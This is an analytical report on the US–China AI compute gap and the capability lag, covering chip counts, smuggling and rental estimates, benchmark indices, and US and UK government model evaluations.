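# Why a large US–China compute gap coexists with a small gap in model capability

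## The two gaps and how they are measured

Developers train AI models on enormous amounts of text using thousands of specialised chips. American firms own most of those chips, and since 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of the best ones to China. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a little-known company in Hangzhou, nevertheless released a language model called V3 that came close to the leading American models on many tests. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which builds on V3 and works through a problem in steps before answering. Industry watchers called R1 a "Sputnik moment" for China's AI industry (Ostrovsky, 2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*).

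The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a capability score for each major model and, where it can, an estimate of the computation used to train it. DeepSeek's R1 scores 139.3 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released four weeks later, scores 138.7 and took about 3.5 × 10²⁶, nearly ninety times as many. This comparison somewhat favours DeepSeek, because R1 reasons in steps and the listed version of Grok 3 does not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released in February 2025 and which can reason in steps, scores 141.6 and took roughly eight times as many operations as R1. Epoch's margins of error for all three scores overlap. At about the same time, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 systems, put China's share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about 15%, against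 roughly three-quarters for the United States.

The compute gap, measured as the ratio between national stocks, was about seven to one in 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The capability gap, measured as how far Chinese models trail American ones in time, was an estimated four to eight months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* gives a British government estimate of four to seven months for the leading Chinese models, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* gives an American government estimate of about eight months for one of them, DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

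### Compute

"Compute" means both the capacity of AI chips to do calculations and the amount of calculation done with them. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Training runs are measured in total FLOP, and chips in FLOP per second.

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is misleading. Between 2022 and June 2026, China received about 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of their computing power, according to the Epoch figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter. Analysts therefore convert each chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format, as Epoch does.

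The Ascend 950DT, an upcoming chip from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, illustrates the conversion and its limits. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in that format. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) lists the Ascend at half that speed, so it counts as half an H100e. But the Ascend reads from its memory at 4 terabytes per second, a little faster than the H100, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a firm runs a large model for users. The Ascend could therefore be worth more than half an H100 on such work, and less on work for which Huawei's software is still immature. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also warns that rated speed may not match real performance.

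AI developers use compute in three ways. Experiment compute goes to trial runs, tests of ideas and failed attempts. The final training run is the long run that produces the base model, which the developer then refines and releases. Inference compute runs the finished model for users, for software agents or to generate training data for the next model. The FLOP totals that analysts publish mostly describe the final run, which is often the smaller part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. It also reports that final runs account for a minority of spending on research compute, based on evidence that emerged after the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the stock market. The cost of under six million dollars that DeepSeek reported for V3 also covered only the final run.

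The ninetyfold ratio between Grok 3 and R1 compares the compute used in two training runs, and the sevenfold ratio between the United States and China compares two national stocks of compute. Neither compares the total compute that two laboratories used. The national ratio is an especially loose guide to that, because most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

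All of this concerns physical compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. R1 came 22 months later, took about a fifth of that and scores more than 13 points higher, so the improvement came from something other than a larger run, whether the design of the models, the data, the training methods, or the supply of stronger models to learn from. Such gains can offset a shortage of chips. If one firm has ten times the physical compute of another, but the second needs only a third as much for the same result, the gap in effective compute is a little over three to one.

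### Capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. An index combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The scores above come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Another common index is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. One can express the capability gap as a difference in scores, in points or per cent, or as a lag, meaning how many months ago the American frontier reached the best Chinese model's current level.

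The score gap and the time lag can give very different impressions of the same pair of models. Suppose American labs release a slightly better model every month. Their best score on an easy test, marked out of 100, rises from 94 in January to 97 in August, while their best score on a hard test rises from 20 to 40. In August a Chinese lab releases a model that scores 94 on the easy test and 20 on the hard one. It is 3% behind on the easy test and 50% behind on the hard test, but seven months behind on both. The easy test is close to saturation, so differences in scores have to shrink as the best models approach the maximum. However good the next American model is, it can gain only three more points on that test.

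Real figures vary just as widely. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28% lower.

Percentages also depend on where a scale starts. On Arena, a website where people pick the better of two anonymous answers, ratings work roughly as in chess. If one model leads another by d points, people should prefer its answer with probability

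1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites Stanford University figures for March 2026 that put the top American model at 1,503 points and the top Chinese model at 1,464, a gap of 2.7%. Under the rating formula, a 39-point gap means that people prefer the American answer about 56 times in 100. In February 2025, R1 trailed by 5 points, or 51 wins to 49. The 2.7% means very little, because the formula uses only differences between ratings. If the scale started a thousand points lower, the same two models would be 8% apart with the same record against each other. The same is true of percentage gaps on the ECI, because Epoch fixed its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

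Measuring the gap as a lag in months avoids this problem but has others. Epoch takes the best Chinese score on a given day and counts back to the last day on which the leading American model scored the same or worse, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model is released, then drops. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. From 2023 to the end of 2025 it averaged seven months and never fell below four, so the date of measurement matters a good deal. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, as newer American models overtook it.

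Scores also rise in jumps as new models come out, so a Chinese score usually falls between two American ones. The blogger scaling01 describes three ways to handle this in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose American models scored 45 in January and 55 in June, and a Chinese model scores 50 in September. The lag is eight months counting from the American model just below it, and three months counting from the one just above, which is also what Epoch's rule would give. A straight line through the American scores gives five and a half months, and scaling01 prefers a fitted line of this sort. This choice alone can make two published lags differ by a few months.

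Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scores 159.4. The Chinese model was thus 5% behind in points. It was also about five months behind in time, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already passed its level in November 2025.

### Six possible explanations

The debate includes six explanations for how a sevenfold gap in chips can coexist with a lag of months in model capability, and several of them could be true at once.

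The simplest explanation for the small capability gap is that returns to compute are weak. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same modest number of points, a large compute ratio produces a small difference in score, even without any special skill on the Chinese side. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates, according to Heffernan, that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would by itself give a lead of about 13 months, or only about three months per doubling.

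Chinese labs may also have better algorithms that get more out of each FLOP. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist quoted in the German broadcaster DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), thinks the chip restrictions forced them to be "more creative and efficient". The article *GLM-5.3*, in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, credits Z.ai with particular strength in post-training, the refinement of a base model after its long initial training run. The model GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. But good methods spread between labs, so this explanation works only if Chinese labs have methods that American labs lack or are slow to adopt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released seven months after R1, took slightly more compute than R1 (4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and scores almost the same, 139.6.

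Imitation is the most contested of the six. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a follower skip part of the leader's work. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Ostrovsky that he would expect a bigger gap without it, and the Institute for Progress estimates that it recovers about half of the 13 months. American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation in September 2026, while Beijing calls the charge baseless. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, told DW that Kimi K3 owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources. She also compared distillation to teaching pupils to pass tests. If the comparison is right, benchmarks understate the real gap.

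American firms may also spend a smaller share of their compute on final training runs, because they serve far more customers and may run far more experiments. Their final runs could then exceed Chinese ones by less than the national compute ratio suggests. Two models in the ECI table fit this explanation. GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over four times as much as Qwen3-Max, which the Chinese firm Alibaba released a month later. Epoch labels both estimates speculative. Grok 3 and R1 do not fit, since the ratio between those two runs was far larger than the ratio between the two countries.

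Rich firms may use their compute inefficiently. Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, again a speculative estimate, and scores 147.4. GPT-5 appeared a month later and scores 150, with less than a seventh as much compute. Both companies are American, so export controls do not explain the difference. Some of the apparent Chinese efficiency could also come from differences in how well firms use their compute.

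The last possibility is delay. A firm has to install its chips, run experiments, train a model and release it before new compute affects any score. Banyan Hill puts the American share of newly supplied AI compute at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. If delay matters, R1 competed against models from the period of the lower share, and the higher share has yet to show fully in scores. The November 2026 scores of 65 against 47 could be an early sign of this, but a weak one, because Artificial Analysis changed its method in the preceding weeks and the new tests happened to count against Chinese models.

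### Evidence of unequal strength

The evidence on these six explanations is uneven. Chip counts are estimates, and those for China are the least reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in its data as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Testers can measure capability directly, but their results depend on the tasks they choose. The Decoder points out that the US government's testing centre found a widening gap in 2026, while Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly steady one. Experiments that change one factor and hold the rest constant give the best evidence of cause and effect, but at a scale far below that of a frontier training run. Company accounts and usage records cover what labs and users actually do, but companies choose most of what they publish, and a comparison between two firms can never hold everything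 else equal. Projections are only as reliable as the trends they extend. Heim told Ostrovsky that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have", and one of those numbers is how each lab divides its compute between experiments, final runs and users.

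## Estimates of the compute gap: chips, sites and spending

No company or government publishes a reliable count of the AI chips that Chinese developers can use, so outside analysts estimate it from vendors' revenue reports, including Nvidia's, customs records of server shipments, satellite images of data centres, and indictments that describe smuggling schemes. Where these sources leave gaps, analysts run Monte Carlo simulations. They give each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, draw from those ranges many thousands of times, and report the median result with an interval that contains 90% of the results. The interval is reliable only if the chosen ranges are realistic.

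### Chips owned and chips in the country

For the ownership data it published in April 2026, Epoch AI estimated total sales of each type of chip from vendors' revenue, then divided the chips among buyers using company filings, analysts' estimates and press reports. By this count, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned over 70%, about 14 times as much.

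Chip ownership is a poor guide to chip use, however. Epoch AI assigns a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, own almost none in these data. Chips that Chinese firms rent from foreign companies likewise count as foreign, and the 5% figure excludes smuggled chips. Google held about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total, but it uses them for search, advertising and cloud customers as well as for its AI models. The data also count chips weeks or months before they are used, because vendors book revenue when they deliver chips to server assemblers.

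Epoch AI calculated the sevenfold ratio in the previous section in October 2026 by combining customs records with estimates of domestic production. The ratio counts chips by location rather than by owner, so an American company's chips in Europe do not add to the American share. This is one reason it is smaller than the ratio for ownership. Another may be that customs records include some chips missing from sales data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the mismatch consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

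### Everything Chinese developers can use

In the spring of 2026 ChinaTalk tried to count every chip that Chinese developers could access by any route. It estimated a total of 2.8 million H100e (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million), out of about 20 million worldwide.

| Route | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign vendors | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Vendors' filings |
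| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation from press reports and court cases |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and Epoch's data on Huawei |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation from known sites and tender documents |

The largest entry, the compute that Chinese customers rent from cloud companies, is also the least certain, because nobody outside those companies knows how much it is. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves firms based in China, and none would answer. The figure for legal chips is fairly well established because public companies sell them and their filings can be checked.

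The table also explains most of the difference between the published shares. Legal purchases plus Huawei's chips, which make up about 700,000 of the 904,000, come to just under 6% of the world total. This roughly matches Epoch's 5%, as expected, because ChinaTalk took both figures from Epoch's data. Adding the other Chinese chipmakers raises the share to about 7%, smuggled chips raise it to 9%, and rented chips raise it to 14%.

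A second ChinaTalk analyst instead estimated how many chips China's AI services need. He thought that chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation feeds and surveillance keep about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Chips that serve users work about 55% of the time, so this load takes 431,000 of them. He put training at 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that trains for four months a year at 80% utilisation supplies about 2,336 hours, so training takes another 128,000 chips, for a total of roughly 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, because many are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. That implies China has bought about 2.8 million.

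The two analysts compared notes only after both had finished, but the match between their estimates is still weak support. The last step multiplies the result by five, using a 20% figure based on conversations and on ranges that other people have proposed. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million chips, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The calculation may also count some idle time twice, because the 20% partly reflects training chips standing idle between runs, which the four-month assumption already covers. The demand count is more useful as a lower bound, and the known services could run on a small fraction of 2.8 million chips.

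An official's speech on a Chinese government website put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second) at the end of 2025, according to a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's supply count. That equals about 1.6 million H100e if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, close to the table's 1.8 million inside China, or half as much if it is for 8-bit arithmetic.

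Later estimates are higher. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress put the Chinese total at 4.6 million H100e by all routes, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than two-thirds of ChinaTalk's median estimate for all of China.

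### Smuggled and rented chips

Court records are most useful on smuggling. US prosecutors charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent servers on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates this hardware at about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100e. These two cases account for about nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100e in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. Most of the allegations are still unproven, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

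Epoch estimates the true total of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with the list, discounts it for false or exaggerated reports, and scales it up for undetected smuggling. Epoch's central guess, based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. This gives a median of about 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of grey-market dealers inside China, which Epoch puts at 38 to 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which it puts at about 200 to 12,000. After an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers, the median is about 700,000. Combining the two estimates gives 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

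Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and find a buyer, so the two methods should roughly agree, and they do. But they are not fully independent, because some cases appear in both and much of the dealer model comes from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. ChinaTalk based its own figure of 452,000 on the same estimate. Epoch's median is higher mainly because Epoch assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, and one B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. New evidence can change these numbers substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public. Even Epoch's upper figure of 1.6 million is only about 8% of the world total, so smuggling alone cannot close the gap.

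Renting chips is generally legal because US rules restrict their sale but leave remote access largely unrestricted, though sanctions checks and limits on end use still apply. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, access to 15,000 B200s at a Japanese cloud provider. At 2.5 H100e each, these chips provide about 37,500 H100e.

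King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that the total is between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The upper bound starts from the 20 million H100e sold since 2022 and subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out chips, and the compute that the leading American labs use. The lower bound adds up the deals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably near it. ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress both estimate about one million. All three of these lower figures have the weakness of depending on the deals that reporters happened to find. ChinaTalk's simulation includes a multiplier for undiscovered deals, but its size is a guess.

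Whether rented chips help to train frontier models is disputed. According to ChinaTalk, the delay in sending data to distant sites probably rules out large training runs. A reader objected that the delay is no real obstacle and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad matter more. The objection seems right, because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly with one another but only occasionally with the engineers who supervise them. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models.

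### Sites, spending and firms

Outsiders can check a single site much more closely than a country. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch estimated the size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which may be the company's largest. Epoch's analysts counted and measured the cooling units on satellite images and worked out how much heat they can remove, which gives the electrical power of the machines inside. They then estimated the mix of chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for the time between sale and installation, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. As a check, the 286-megawatt capacity of the four buildings with dense cooling lies between the capacities of the backup generators (230 megawatts) and the electrical substation (304 megawatts).

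The images also show when each building began operating, because moving fans leave coloured traces. Based on this evidence, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at 19,000 H100e in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. The August 2026 figure is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest, and about 3% of ChinaTalk's total for China. Power is not the constraint at Horinger. According to an analysis cited by Xataka, Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Chinese ones, so a Chinese site would deliver about 40% of the compute of an Nvidia site with the same power.

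Counts of sites are biased because they can easily miss sites with secretive owners. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned clusters because it lacked information.

The ratio of US to Chinese spending is close to the ratio based on customs data. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, about 7.5 times the roughly $102 billion projected for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Spending is an imperfect measure of each side's compute, however. Epoch notes that smuggled servers can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which would make the compute gap larger than the spending gap. Some American spending would have the opposite effect because it builds capacity for Chinese customers, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia,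 that Oracle runs for ByteDance. Private investment in AI was 23 times as large in the United States as in China in 2025, but that figure leaves out Chinese state funds.

Individual developers also differ greatly in revenue and compute. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. One estimate in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* is that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. If five Chinese companies shared that amount equally, each would have about a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and a smaller lab such as Moonshot would probably have much less.

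### The ratio by definition

| What the ratio compares | American side | Chinese side | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, end of 2025 | Over 70% of world compute (five companies) | Just over 5% | About 14 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Chips owned, projected for 2026 | – | Under 5% of the American total | Over 20 to 1 | King |
| Chips in the country, since 2022 | 72% of world compute | About 10% | About 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |
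| Chips usable by any route, spring 2026 | About 17 million H100e (all of the world outside China's share) | 2.8 million H100e | About 6 to 1 (range 3 to 10) | ChinaTalk |
| Compute for training, October 2026 | – | – | About 16 to 1 | ServerNews, citing the Institute for Progress |
| One site, August 2026 | Colossus 2, about 1.2 million H100e | Horinger, 81,000 H100e | About 14 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Capital spending, 2026 | $764 billion | $102 billion | About 7.5 to 1 | Heffernan |

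"Tenfold" is a round number near the middle of the estimates in this table, none of which is exactly ten. The ratio is lower when it includes every chip that Chinese firms can access, and higher when it covers only the chips they own or the compute used for training. The training ratio matters most for the capability gap, but it is also the hardest to observe because labs do not disclose how they divide their compute.

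### What an H100-equivalent hides

All these counts are based on peak arithmetic speed, which can undervalue some chips. Nvidia designed the H20, for example, to comply with the export rules, and China legally bought about 1.5 million of them. They count as only 224,000 H100e because each has about 15% of an H100's peak arithmetic speed. But ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving users because of its fast memory.

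To produce each token, or small piece of text, a chip running a language model has to fetch the parameters it needs from memory and do a few simple calculations on each. If each step requires reading 100 gigabytes, a chip that reads 4 terabytes per second can take at most 40 steps a second, and one that reads 8 terabytes per second can take at most 80, however fast either does arithmetic. Developers get more text from each step by handling many users at once, but memory speed often remains the bottleneck.

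Huawei's Ascend 950DT has half the memory speed and about half the memory of Nvidia's newer B300, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) models Huawei's chip against the same Nvidia chip, which it calls the GB300. It estimates Nvidia's advantage at about 2x in memory, 3–5x in raw arithmetic and inference, and 8–10x in training a frontier model. It also estimates that the two chips use about the same energy per token. Cunningham's estimates come from an engineering model and need confirmation from measurements of real systems.

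Training is harder on the weaker chip for several reasons. It depends more on arithmetic, and thousands of chips have to exchange updates at every step, so one slow or broken machine can hold up all the others. A cluster of many weak chips also has to move more data between chips than a cluster of a few strong ones, and this is slower than reading from memory. According to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, eight B200s together read from their own memory at 64 terabytes per second but exchange data with one another at only 14.4. Software is another obstacle. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, describe Huawei's programming tools as unstable and poorly documented next to Nvidia's, and note that ByteDance and Tencent planned to run trained models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training.

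Training on Chinese chips is still possible. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its model LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 10²⁵ FLOP and used chips of the Ascend 910B class. At peak speed, 50,000 such chips perform about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and would finish the run in six days. Large Huawei clusters, though, have achieved only about 30% of their peak speed, and at that rate the run would take about 20 days. Failures, restarts and communication delays would lengthen it to about 33. Meituan's claim is plausible, though nobody outside the company has verified it. Cunningham estimates that a larger run, on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3, would take 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and about five on the same number of GB300s.

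These differences change the national ratio less than one might expect. On paper, a GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If it is worth eight to ten Ascend 910Cs in training, each 910C is worth roughly a quarter to a third of an H100, rather than the three-quarters used in the H100e count. Applying the same discount to all 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips would cut ChinaTalk's total from 2.8 million to about 2.3 million. The ratio against the rest of the world would rise from about six to one to between seven and eight to one. Leaving out the rented chips as well would raise it to about 14 to one, close to the sixteenfold advantage that the Institute for Progress estimates for training compute. The ratio therefore depends more on how much rented compute goes into Chinese training runs than on the quality of Huawei's chips.

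H100e can also overstate or understate how well Nvidia's chips serve users. It understates the H20 and Nvidia's newest systems, which combine fast memory with fast links between chips and can calculate with 4-bit numbers at about twice their 8-bit speed. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. US rules bar sales of Nvidia's newest chips to Chinese buyers, so the American advantage in serving users has probably grown faster than the chip counts suggest.

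## Tests of the capability gap: benchmark indices and government evaluations

Measurements of the capability gap vary about as widely as measurements of the compute gap. In the spring of 2026, DeepSeek's own results showed its V4 Pro matching American models that were two months old, while US government testers found that it matched one that was eight months old. Estimates of the gap for 2026 range from under 3% to 28%. Evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, as Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, but the size of the gap depends on the tests, the scale and, to some extent, who does the testing.

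### Independent indices

The average lag of seven months covers 2023 to 2025, when Epoch AI found every frontier model to be American. For 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. It found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months and 8 ECI points since January. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, but OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart, so the estimated lag depends a good deal on how points are converted into months. The scores are also uncertain, with margins of error running from 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and from 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro. For a later pair, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months.

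Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while American labs sell access to their best models and hold some back. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, for example, as unreleased. These tests compare released models, so the gap between the best models inside the labs may be different.

The Artificial Analysis index shows a larger and growing gap. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash each had 32, below the 36 of Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. In the November scores from Tom's Hardware, the new American leader, Claude Fable 5.2, has 65 and the best Chinese model has 47, which would widen the gap from 12 points to 18.

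Arena's ratings give much smaller gaps. In the week of 16 to 22 November, the best American model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3, had 1,488, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). That 39-point gap is the same as in Stanford's figures for March. But the same list has Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, tied at 1,503 with the new Claude Fable 5.2, and Kimi K3.1 Pro six points below the older K3. Voters apparently can no longer tell the best models apart on everyday questions, whichever country they come from. The gap is wider where the result is easier to judge. In Arena's ranking for building web pages, Fable 5.2 leads the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, by 73 points, so people prefer its page about 60% of the time.

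The figure of around 3% that China Daily printed in October came from Bloomberg Intelligence, which used scores on LiveBench, a benchmark of automatically graded questions that is scored out of 100.

### Government evaluations

The US government's tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber attacks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then turned the results into one ability score per model, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

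1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimates model abilities and task difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. It reports the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. If V4 Pro solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time, a difference of 43 percentage points. If V4 Pro solves another task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.8% of the time, a difference of about 3 points. The ability scale has no maximum, so the gap on it does not shrink as success rates approach 100%. V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

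CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also estimated a lag for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. It found that the model's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, then six months old. A day after the release, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used the Artificial Analysis index instead and matched the model with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old. Z.ai itself placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8 on coding. The estimated lag is therefore two, three or six months, depending on whose tests are used.

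*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report of 23 July by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber attacks and gives no lag in months. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known weaknesses in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets in exploiting each. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 reached it on none of the 41, while the strongest American models reached it on 20 on average. The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 and the strongest American models to step 28.5.

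Kimi K3 was still the best open-weight model the two institutes had tested on these tasks. GLM-5.2 got only to step 11, while K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models. The result is preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone because Moonshot's hosting limited what the testers could run. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may have caused the shortfall.

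### Close in mathematics, far apart in cyber attacks

The choice of subjects has a large effect on the measured gap. These are some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, as percentages:

| Domain | Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 0.9 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
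| Science | FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.0 | 4.5 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 81.0 | 5.7 |
| Software | PortBench | 41.7 | 78.0 | 36.3 |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive Diamond | 39.3 | 70.5 | 31.2 |
| Cyber | ExploitBench | 21.4 | 40.7 | 19.3 |

Both models score near the maximum on the mathematics tests, so those tests can no longer separate them. This explains less of the small differences on FrontierScience and SWE-bench Verified, where both models have room to improve. The large differences are all on tests of long tasks done with tools: rewriting a program in another language (PortBench), solving hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) or building a working attack (ExploitBench). SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix reported faults in existing software, also consists of long tasks done with tools, so length alone does not explain the large differences.

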